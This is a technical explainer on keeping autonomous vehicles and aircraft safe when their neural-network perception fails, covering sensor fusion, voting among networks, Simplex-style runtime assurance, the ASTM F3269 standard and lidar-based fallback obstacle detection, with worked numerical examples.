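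Related projects come closer to a real perception system. Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues ran a hypervisor on a drone that uses a deep network to follow moving targets. In *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues split Apollo, a widely used self-driving framework, in the same way and moved its control component from Linux to a real-time operating system.

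### Marking bad data

Isolating programs from each other doesn't stop bad data from passing through the proper channel. If the example vehicle's camera network crashes, the field for the distance to the nearest obstacle must still contain something when the planner next reads it.

A zero is ambiguous. A distance of zero means an obstacle is at the bumper, so the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while an object count of zero means the road is empty. If the next stage averages the sensors' distance readings, a zero from the camera, 20 metres from the lidar and 20.5 metres from the radar give 13.5 metres, which no sensor measured.

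A frozen last value can be worse because it looks valid. Suppose the last reading put a stationary pedestrian 35 metres ahead, and the vehicle continues at 10 metres per second. After 2.5 seconds she is 10 metres away, which is the vehicle's braking distance, but the reported distance is still 35 metres. A check for sudden jumps finds none. Because the distance stays constant, tracking software might even infer that the obstacle is moving ahead at the vehicle's own speed.

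An explicit "no data" prevents both mistakes if the receiving software is designed to handle it. Each message can carry a timestamp, an expiry time and a validity flag, which the sender sets to show whether the content is usable. The timestamp should record when the camera captured the light, because a timestamp from when the network finished would leave out the processing delay. The expiry time depends on how much position error the planner can tolerate. If the limit is one metre, a list expires after a tenth of a second at 10 metres per second, or about three frames. At 30 metres per second, it expires after one frame.

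When a faulty vision component's output is blocked, the receiver needs a default value in its place, and no single number suits every receiver. A default distance of 0 metres triggers the brakes, while one of 200 metres indicates that the road is clear. A planner can instead treat the area that only the camera covers as unknown and slow down.

Messages can also go wrong in transit. AUTOSAR adds a small header with a counter to expose lost and repeated messages, a checksum to expose corrupted ones, and an identifier for the data. A timeout detects when messages stop arriving. These checks protect only the link. If the camera hangs and the network keeps processing the same picture, every new list still gets a fresh counter and a valid checksum. To detect this, the camera has to number its frames, and that number has to stay with the data all the way to the planner.

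A system can also survive more failures if a failed component outputs nothing instead of a plausible value. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) showed that a system with n sensors can tolerate n − 1 failures if it can detect each one, since it drops the failed sensors. If failed sensors keep supplying plausible values, more than half of the sensors must be working correctly.

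### Merging estimates

Marzullo's rule deals with those silent failures. Each of n sensors supplies an interval that should contain the true value, and the designers assume that at most f of these intervals are wrong. The rule returns the smallest interval that contains every point found in at least n − f of the sensors' intervals.

Suppose the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. The camera gives [35, 41] metres, the lidar [19.5, 20.5] and the radar [18, 22], and the designers allow for one fault. A point then has to lie in at least two of the three intervals:

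| Distance | Intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 18 to 19.5 m | radar |
| 19.5 to 20.5 m | lidar and radar |
| 20.5 to 22 m | radar |
| 35 to 41 m | camera |

The result is [19.5, 20.5]. The camera's interval does not overlap it, so the camera must be faulty and the system can discard its estimate. An average of the three midpoints would have put the pedestrian at 26 metres. The vehicle has one second to spare before it must brake, and a 6-metre error would use up 0.6 seconds of that.

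The rule works because at least n − f of the n intervals contain the true value when no more than f sensors are faulty. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) used a theorem prover to check that the result always contains the true value under this condition.

The guarantee does not hold when two sensors are faulty. For example, the camera might miss the pedestrian and measure a lorry parked behind her, while the radar also locks on to the lorry and gives [34, 38]. The rule then returns [35, 38] and wrongly identifies the lidar as faulty, although it is the only sensor that is right. Faults that move from one sensor to another can have the same effect. If the camera fails briefly and then the radar does, a system that combines readings from both moments has two faulty sensors.

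The readings must also refer to the same moment. Marzullo widens old readings by the most that the value could have changed since the measurement. If the distance can change by at most 10 metres per second, a reading widens by a metre at each end for every tenth of a second since it was taken.

Learned components add a further difficulty because their intervals are usually statistical. If a network's intervals contain the true distance 95 per cent of the time, the network counts as faulty in one reading out of twenty. With three such sensors whose errors are independent, two or more are wrong in about 0.7 per cent of readings, and the guarantee does not hold for those readings. Wider intervals make this rarer but make the result less precise.

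Even when the guarantee holds, the rule can't always identify which sensor is wrong. If the camera had given [20.8, 23], it would contradict the lidar but overlap with the radar. The result would become [19.5, 22], and either the camera or the lidar could be wrong. Rushby points out that the result can also change abruptly. If the camera's interval drifts towards the others, the result widens from one metre to 2.5 metres as soon as the camera's interval touches the radar's, and this jump can pass through the controls as a jolt.

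A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids the jump by taking the (f + 1)th largest lower limit and the (f + 1)th smallest upper limit, which gives [19.5, 22] in both cases. The resulting interval is sometimes wider than necessary. Both methods need a separate estimate from the camera, which a network trained jointly on camera and lidar data may never produce.

### Voting among networks

Intervals suit distances. For a yes-or-no matter such as whether there is a pedestrian at a given spot, designers can train several different networks and let them vote. Suppose each of three networks misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and reports one at 1 per cent of empty spots, and suppose for now that they err independently:

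| Votes needed | Pedestrians missed | Empty spots reported |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| Two of three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Three of three | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When two networks disagree, there is no majority. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) pairs networks that use different numerical precision, and its voter returns "undecided" in this case, which is another form of "no data".

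The figures in the table assume that failures are independent, which separate development doesn't ensure. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same pictures also share any labelling mistakes in them.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure of how much the detectors' errors overlap. It takes the proportion of inferences in each picture that all the detectors get wrong, averages this over all pictures, and subtracts the average from one. If the detectors share one error in every twenty inferences, the score is 0.95. No way of combining the detectors could do better than this score, and a majority vote among three can do worse because it also fails when two are wrong.

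Another measure is the share of a vote's expected benefit that it delivers in practice. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls this redundancy effectiveness and applies it to programs written by language models, but the idea also applies to vision components. In the table, a two-of-three vote should cut misses from 100 in 10,000 to about 3, a reduction of 97. If a test found 40 misses, the actual reduction would be 60, and the effectiveness about 62 per cent.

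### Failing together

A small overlap matters most when the components are good. Suppose two channels, say a camera network and a lidar, each miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. Now assume that 5 per cent of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both:

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

Both sensors now miss the same obstacle about once in 200,000 obstacles, 500 times as often as before. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of these joint misses, and the coincidences in the second term account for about 0.2 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the figure for a real pair of sensors would have to come from testing.

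exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains that the standard uses the term *dependent failures* for those whose joint probability is not the simple product of the separate ones. They include both cascading and common-cause failures. Freedom from interference rules out only the cascading kind, so two perfectly partitioned programs can still fail together when their shared power supply does. Part 9 of the standard, from ISO (2018), therefore covers the analysis of dependent failures as a subject of its own.

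Adding a third channel that is exposed to the same cause leaves the figure at about 1 in 200,000, but reducing the shared portion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent improves it to about 1 in a million. Pairing the camera network with a lidar instead of a second camera network may help reduce the shared portion, because a lidar needs no daylight and its range measurements do not depend on labelled pictures, though thick fog or a wrong system clock can still affect both.

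## What takes over when a learned component is switched off?

Once the planner stops using the camera network's list, something else has to keep the vehicle safe. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted decision module switches control from a capable but unverified component to a simple verified one. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on control systems. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, makes the general argument for the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

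Sha questioned the common belief that several different versions of a program make a system robust. Budgets are limited, so three versions have to share the effort that could have gone into one. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, uses the standard formula R(t) = exp(−λt) for the probability of completing a mission of length t without a failure, where λ is the failure rate. If a single version fails in 10 per cent of missions, and a third of the effort means three times the failure rate, each of the three versions works in 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of missions. A two-of-three vote among them then fails in 18 per cent of missions, even if their failures are independent. Voting is more reliable when the single version is already good. If that version fails in 1 per cent of missions, the vote fails in about 0.3 per cent.

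The alternative is to put the effort into one simple component that can replace a complex one. Sorting is an easy case. A fast new sorting program may contain bugs, but a few lines of code can check that its output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, the system sorts the original list with a slow program that someone has proved correct, so the final list is right whatever the new program does.

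A vehicle can't undo a bad command, because it has already moved by the time the command turns out to be bad. The decision module therefore has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student can drive badly as long as the instructor takes over in time.

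### The recoverable set

The decision module needs the *recoverable set*, R, which contains every state from which the fallback, if it took over immediately, would keep the system safe from then on. A state consists of the quantities that determine what can happen next, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from an obstacle. Checking only whether the next state is safe is not enough, because a vehicle one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 10 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the collision.

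The switching rule is to leave the learned component in control only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where x is the current state, T is the time until the next check, and Reach(x, T) is the set of all states that the system could enter by then, whatever the learned component commands. If even one of those states lies outside R, the fallback takes over immediately.

Suppose the system starts in R. If the rule leaves the learned component in control, the system will still be in R at the next check. If the rule triggers a switch, the fallback takes over from a state in R, which it can handle by definition. The same reasoning applies at every later check and requires no assumptions about the learned component, so the method suits a neural network that nobody can verify.

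For the example vehicle, let v be its speed and d its distance from a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage. A state is recoverable if

d ≥ 0.2v + v²/10

At 10 metres per second, that comes to 2 + 10, or 12 metres. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle can travel another metre before the next check, so the fallback has to take over unless the obstacle is at least 13 metres away. The distance grows quickly with speed:

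| Speed | Check interval and brake delay | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| 10 m/s | 3 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| 30 m/s | 9 m | 90 m | 99 m |

The check interval and brake delay use up 0.3 seconds of the one second the vehicle has to react to a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

The table leaves out any acceleration before the switch. If the learned component could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the fallback took over, the stopping distance would rise from 13 metres to about 13.5. Other assumptions matter more. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 23 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second covers another 3.5 metres in the 2.3 seconds before it stops. A proof that the fallback is safe on a dry road with stationary obstacles doesn't cover either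 case.

For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, engineers can calculate the recoverable set with one line of algebra. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can also derive a fallback and a decision module together when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear. There is no direct method for nonlinear systems, which has limited the use of the classic Simplex architecture.

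Musau and colleagues avoid working out the whole set in advance. They built a Simplex system on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the software assumes that the car keeps to its current command and computes boxes that enclose every position it could reach within a short horizon. If a box touches a wall or an obstacle, a safety controller takes over. The boxes always err on the large side, so inaccuracy in the calculation can cause a needless switch but can't make the system miss a collision, provided that the model of the car's motion is right. This test differs from the rule above because a command can be free of collisions for the length of the horizon and still leave the car where the safety controller can't save it. The horizon therefore has to be long enough for the safety controller to act.

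One of the team's learned controllers steered the car using camera images. The safety check didn't need the images, because the team assumed the car's environment was known in advance.

### Checking the plan instead of the fallback

The classic design needs a fallback proved safe in advance. Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues introduced, replaces that proof with checks during operation. The fallback may be a neural network and may make mistakes.

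The learned component proposes the next command, and a second controller adds further commands to form a complete plan that should bring the system to safety. The decision module then simulates the plan from the current state. If the system stays safe throughout the plan, and would stay safe forever by repeating the plan's last command, the module stores the plan and carries out its first step. Otherwise, it discards the new plan and carries out the next step of the stored plan.

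Suppose the example vehicle is 15 metres from an obstacle, and the learned component proposes to hold 10 metres per second for the next tenth of a second. The second controller adds braking to a standstill. The combined plan needs 13 metres, so the decision module accepts it. It accepts the same plan at 14 metres and at 13. At 12 metres, the new plan would end a metre past the obstacle, so the module rejects it and uses the plan stored at 13 metres, whose next step is to brake. The vehicle stops exactly at the obstacle, so a real design would add a margin.

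Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, because the module then always has a safe plan stored. The guarantee holds even if both controllers produce nonsense, or if a calculation takes too long and the module has to abandon it.

The method gives up some of the simplicity that Sha wanted. The decision module now needs an accurate model of the system and enough computing power to run it ahead of real time. If there is noise or disturbance, the module has to compute every state the plan could lead to instead of running a single simulation. Each plan must also end safely. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to end up in something like a circle that crosses nobody else's path. The safety proof doesn't show that the system does anything useful, since a module that rejected every plan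 for a parked car would satisfy it. A second theorem shows that the learned component keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable, but this assumes that the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists and that the decision module accepts every safe plan.

In one of two simulated tests, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side, and the module rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All twelve arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In the other test, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. When those networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required minimum of 1,500 feet,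 the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet, in a case where the original system caused a collision.

Such narrow margins are expected from a module that intervenes only when it must, and the four-aircraft case supports this reading. Both systems were safe there, but the original kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and pushed them much further off course. The simulation's speed is a greater concern. On the team's laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, which is less than four times faster for fifteen aircraft simulated in turn on one processor. With a decision every two seconds, the module could look only about seven seconds ahead.

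### The aviation standard

In aviation this idea is called run-time assurance. The standard for it is F3269, which the standards body ASTM first published in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but it may also suit parts of crewed ones.

The standard calls the learned component a "complex function", its term for anything developed without the aviation industry's accepted assurance practices. It calls the fallback the "recovery function". A safety monitor and a switch serve as the decision module, and an input manager checks the data that they and the fallback receive. Every part except the complex function must be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that it was developed rigorously. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second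 edition, if the network's job is critical enough to normally require level A, the highest level of assurance, then the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need level A.

The standard sets two limits. If the system goes beyond the outer limit, the "predefined bounds", the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit is the threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback. On the example vehicle, the outer limit is contact with the obstacle, and the inner limit is 13 metres from it at a speed of 10 metres per second. The designer has to account for every delay between the two limits, from the arrival of sensor data to the end of the recovery.

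The standard also limits where the aircraft may use the complex function. The designer works out D_M, the set of operating points at which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF, the set at which some fallback can keep the system safe. The permitted domain is their overlap:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

The example vehicle's brakes would work in thick fog, but a monitor that relies on lidar might not. If the monitor didn't work and the same rule applied, fog would lie outside the overlap, and the vehicle could not drive on its camera network in fog, even if the network handled fog well.

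The method appeals to makers of learned components because the safety case rests on the parts around the network, so they can improve the network after certification with little change to the approval. ASTM warns designers not to use the method to excuse a poor complex function. The method doesn't depend on machine learning. One appendix applies it to a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control from the pilot, who is treated as the unassured function, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

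### A camera network on a runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network that processes camera images. The network estimates the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and that estimate guides the steering. The surrounding system has to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it more often than necessary, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is also a hazard. Cofer's company, Collins Aerospace, built the demonstration with partners in the Assured Autonomy program run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The design followed the 2017 edition of the standard.

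Three monitors estimate the cross-track error by conventional means. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. The second finds the painted centreline with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or has the larger expected error, and it also resets the GPS monitor's position. The third adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate from the other two, and is used when neither is available.

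This order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. An assumed GPS velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the position off by 3 metres after a minute. An assumed constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it off by only half a metre after 10 seconds, but by 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover only a short gap. The centreline monitor also works from camera images, so a dirty lens could disable it along with the network, but wouldn't affect GPS or the inertial sensors.

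A selector picks the monitor with the best confidence estimate, and a contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The manager bases its choice on the aircraft's current position and a prediction of where the aircraft would stop, which is another form of the recoverable set. SLOW shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, so the aircraft may not have to stop. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and its result helps the system recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

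These commands change only the aircraft's speed. The network still guides the aircraft at SLOW, and it needs no guidance at HALT, so the team avoided building and verifying a second way of steering.

To test the system, the team deliberately used badly trained versions of the network. One was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and, according to Cofer, kept the aircraft safe. He does not report the number of runs, the success rate or the number of needless stops, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how reliably. He also questions whether anyone can build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. This may well be possible on a runway, because the runway's position is in a database and GPS can locate the aircraft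 on it.

### Choosing among several networks

A simple fallback usually performs worse than the network it replaces, and switching to a second network might avoid that loss. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a paper by He and Schumann on work led from NASA's Ames Research Center, applies this idea to a similar taxiing task. The design has two networks for the same job. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other one does and, if so, switches to it. If neither does, an assured fallback takes over as before.

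To find out when each network works best, He and Schumann ran the whole system in a flight simulator under many conditions. They let a statistical model choose each new test so that the runs concentrated on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The first network was better overall, but dirt on certain parts of the lens stopped it from working. The second was less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when dirt appears in one of those areas. A network trained on images from 9 a.m. did badly after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway, and one rule limits operation to between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.

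In an earlier version of the work, He and Schumann give one complete switching rule. The system may change to the second network if centreline tracking is active, the time is after 11 a.m., the image has been too blurred for at least 10 seconds, and the second network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. The two waiting periods prevent rapid switching back and forth. But at an assumed taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, the aircraft travels 50 metres in those 10 seconds while relying on a network that may be unable to process the image correctly, so a faster safety check has to protect the aircraft during that time.

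He and Schumann argue that the monitor provides an assured result that the newly active network is performing safely, even though the network is not assured. That seems too strong, because the monitor can establish that current conditions resemble those in which the network did well in simulation, but not that the network will interpret the next image correctly. The choice of network can also be circular, since some of the rules depend on the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which comes from the networks' own output. If the active network is wrong about the position, the monitor may keep the wrong network active. He and Schumann acknowledge that none of the monitor's signals contains the true values, and that they treat the navigation data they added as unverified. They report tests of the networks but not of the switching. For now, the evidence supports using a second network to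 maintain performance, with a verified fallback still available.

### When the state is unknown

Every guarantee so far depends on a correct estimate of the state. The decision module can step in when a learned component steers badly because it can still measure where the vehicle is. If the faulty component is the one that measures where things are, the module loses the input it needs to decide when to step in.

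Suppose the example vehicle gets its distances only from the camera network. A pedestrian is 12 metres ahead, but the network puts her at 35. Because 35 is above the 13-metre threshold, the decision module leaves the network in control. If the network misses her completely, the module has no distance to compare. In both cases, the vehicle hits her even though the switching rule works as designed.

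The module can allow for a sensor error that has a known limit. If a lidar's distance can be wrong by at most half a metre, the module adds that to the threshold and switches at 13.5 metres. When Marzullo's rule merges several sensors, the module can use the near end of the merged interval. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for errors of 0.1 units in their robots' positions and velocities, and the extra calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds. But no margin is large enough to cover a vision network that fails to detect a pedestrian, because that error has no maximum.

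The ASTM standard imposes the same limit by requiring that the fallback accept only assured data from the input manager. The input manager can check raw data for range, timing and consistency, and can combine several poor sensors into a better estimate. But an object list can be plausible and still false, and the input manager can't assure it without an independent source to compare it with. The successful designs have such a source. Cofer's aircraft has GPS, and Musau's racing car drives in an environment known in advance. A vehicle on an open street has no database of pedestrians, so it needs a second, verified way of detecting obstacles.

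Another approach is to work backwards from the safety of the whole system. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a keynote talk by Pasareanu (2024), describes replacing the perception network in the analysis with a simple model of its possible behaviour, either probabilistic or worst-case. Software then derives the conditions that the network's output must meet for the system to stay safe, and a monitor checks those conditions during operation. The monitor's thresholds are better justified as a result, but it may still accept a false output that meets every condition.

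The stored plans of Black-Box Simplex help a little, because the vehicle can carry one out without new pictures. But a plan is only as reliable as the distances the module used to check it. Suppose the network stops detecting a pedestrian 30 metres away, and a monitor takes two seconds to notice. Every plan since then has passed its check because the road appeared empty. The vehicle is now 10 metres from her and needs 12 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 4.5 metres per second.

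## How can the fallback work if it also has to see?

A vehicle that has switched off the neural network that processes its camera images still needs to detect obstacles. A second neural network doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can verify that one either. One solution is to give the fallback an easier perception task that conventional software can do. Another is to plan ahead so that the vehicle can reach safety without the lost information.

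### Asking less of the fallback

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues) separates what a vehicle needs to complete its trip from what it needs to avoid a collision. To overtake a cyclist, the vehicle has to recognise her as a cyclist and predict where she will go, but to avoid hitting her it only has to detect that something is there.

The team, which includes Lui Sha, chose this task after looking at four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three, the automated system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The team cautions that these errors did not necessarily cause the crashes.

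The reduced task leaves out most of what a camera network produces. A path is free of collisions if it stays outside the combined area of all obstacles, O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M, and the vehicle can determine that area without identifying which part of it is a car. An obstacle's height matters only if the vehicle might fit underneath, as with an overhead sign. Only overestimates of distance need a strict limit, because they can cause a crash, while underestimates cause some needless braking. The fallback can also ignore anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has detected, because the vehicle would have to hit that obstacle first. It therefore only has to find a line on the road, at the obstacle's nearest point, that the vehicle must not cross.

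The fallback doesn't have to predict an obstacle's path either. It uses the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration to work out everywhere the obstacle could be by the time the vehicle has stopped.

### Finding obstacles by geometry

*Perception Simplex* (2022), by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, builds a complete safety system around this task. It relies on Depth Clustering, a conventional lidar algorithm by Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road, and works upwards. At each point it computes the slope of the line from the point below:

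α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height between the two points, and Δx is the horizontal distance between them. The slope is 0 degrees along a flat road and 90 degrees up a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, a threshold the team chose, the algorithm counts that point and all those above it as part of an obstacle.

Suppose one beam hits the road 18 metres away, and the next hits a box 20 metres away at a height of 0.3 metres. The slope between the two points is arctan(0.3/2), or 8.5 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the second point as road. If a third beam also hits the box, the slope between the two points on the box is 90 degrees, and the algorithm detects it. Two beams on a vertical surface are always enough, because the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more.

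Because the beam angles are fixed, engineers can calculate how high each beam is at any distance, and therefore how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it every time. Bansal and colleagues call this the *detectability model* and simplify it to a straight line:

y ≥ ax + b

The obstacle's height is y, its distance is x, and a and b depend on the lidar and how high it sits on the vehicle. The beams spread out, so the minimum height grows with distance. For the roof lidar in a public dataset from Waymo, the robotaxi company, the exact limit stayed below half a metre throughout the 75-metre range.

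The model holds only under three conditions:

- **Every beam returns.** A beam that meets a solid surface within range must produce a usable signal.
- **The obstacle is wide enough.** Otherwise it can fit between two neighbouring measurements. Waymo's lidar measures every 0.136 degrees, so a post 10 centimetres wide cannot slip through within about 42 metres. With the 1-degree steps of the lidar in the team's simulation, the distance is less than 6 metres.
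- **A beam hits the road first.** The algorithm needs a point on the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's lowest roof beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so other sensors have to cover anything closer.

### From detection range to speed limit

In Perception Simplex, ordinary self-driving software drives the vehicle, and the lidar algorithm runs beside it. Whenever either updates its list of obstacles, a decision module checks the lidar algorithm's list for obstacles that the learned detector has missed. If the vehicle could collide with one of these before stopping, the module applies the emergency brake.

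The module's guarantee covers missed obstacles but not bad planning, because it releases the brake once the learned detector finds the obstacle, even if the ordinary planner then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle, and the module cannot compare the two.

Braking helps only if the lidar algorithm detects the obstacle early enough. Let D be the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. Let a be the braking deceleration and L the total delay before braking starts. The vehicle can stop in time if D is at least vL + v²/2a, so its highest safe speed is

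v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With the example vehicle's brakes and delays, a D of 13 metres gives 10 metres per second, which matches the earlier switching rule.

Bad weather shortens D. As a rule of thumb, the lidar's range falls in proportion to how strongly the air weakens the beam. With the typical values the team cites, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A 100-metre lidar reaches 10 metres in haze, and the example vehicle has to slow to 8.6 metres per second. In dense fog the lidar reaches 1 metre, so a roof-mounted beam would not reach the road and the vehicle would have to stop.

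### The tests

The team first ran the lidar algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled objects, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic comparison found that the algorithm had adequately detected 7,402 of them. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. It concluded that the algorithm had not missed any objects.

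That is a good result, though it depends on how the team itself judged the 163 apparent failures. Many of the 7,565 cases must also be the same object in successive frames, so they are not all independent.

For the second test, the team connected Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, to a driving simulator. The simulated car started 10 to 100 metres from a vehicle in its path, at a speed of 5 to 40 metres per second. The team ran each combination of distance and speed ten times in each of three configurations, 2,400 runs in all. In the first configuration, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which gave the best result physically possible. In the third, the team injected faults by removing the obstacle from the learned detector's output, so that only the lidar algorithm could find it.

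With a braking deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, the formula gave a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres an hour. The limit applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It implies that detection was certain only within about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres.

Below the limit, the runs with injected faults ended as well as those with immediate full braking. From some starting positions, no system could have stopped the car in time. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop, so it cannot stop within 10. Above the limit, the faults led to more collisions than immediate braking did, as expected from the theory. The car still stopped in time in some of these runs, partly because the straight line in the model is conservative.

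The runs support the guarantee but don't test it closely, because starting speeds rose in steps of 5 metres per second and the nearest to the limit were 15 and 20. The calculation also assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the worst computing times measured for the safety software add up to 48. Using 48 milliseconds lowers the limit to about 17.4 metres per second, a small change that matters because the limit is supposed to be exact.

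### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to air taxis, small passenger aircraft that take off and land vertically. The lidar is on the underside, and the fallback is to stop descending and hover. An obstacle in the middle of the landing site leaves no clear ground for the algorithm to start from, so the software compares the lowest beam's measured distance with the aircraft's height above the site. If the measured distance is too short, something is in the way.

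The original system assumes a fixed braking deceleration, which has to be the lowest that could ever occur. For the air taxi, the team set it at 1.34 metres per second squared, allowing for strong wind, a full load and two failed engines. An aircraft without faults can brake more than three times as hard, so the fixed value makes it descend more slowly than necessary. In the new version, the flight controller continually estimates the available deceleration, and the safety software uses the lowest recent estimate.

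In simulated landings from 100 metres, this cut the landing time by 34.2 per cent. The aircraft stopped above the obstacle when it was directly below or 2 metres to the side, and landed normally when it was 3 metres to the side and out of the aircraft's path. There were no collisions, but the team used no learned detector and instead treated every obstacle that the lidar algorithm found as one that a network had missed.

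The faster descent weakens the guarantee. Suppose the aircraft is certain to detect an obstacle at 20 metres and can slow at 4.25 metres per second squared, the average in the simulation. Ignoring delays, it is allowed to descend at 13 metres per second. If a gust and an engine failure suddenly cut the deceleration to 1.34, it needs 63 metres to stop. The software lowers the speed limit immediately, but an obstacle that appears while the aircraft is still slowing down may be too close to avoid. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a collision would require several unlikely events at the same time.

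Hovering is also a less satisfactory end state than a vehicle stopped at the roadside. If the obstacle stays where it is and the network still can't detect it, the aircraft hovers until a person intervenes.

### Keeping an escape plan

A robot may not need a second way to detect obstacles if it can always get to a place where it doesn't need to detect them. For example, a delivery drone that has landed in an empty field is safe whether or not its camera works. The Stanford paper *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) develops this idea and calls a set of such safe states a *recovery set*. Once the robot is in the set, a simple rule keeps it there, using only the measurements still available after the failure.

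In model predictive control (MPC), a planner works out commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then plans again. The fallback-safe version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan is meant to achieve the robot's goal and uses the camera network. The escape plan uses only the surviving measurements and has to end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps.

Both plans start with the same command, so if the monitor trips at the next step, the robot has already carried out the first command of the escape plan and can continue with the rest. Black-Box Simplex stores plans in a similar way. The Stanford planner uses an assumed limit on the error in the network's estimate, and the escape plan has to work for every error within that limit.

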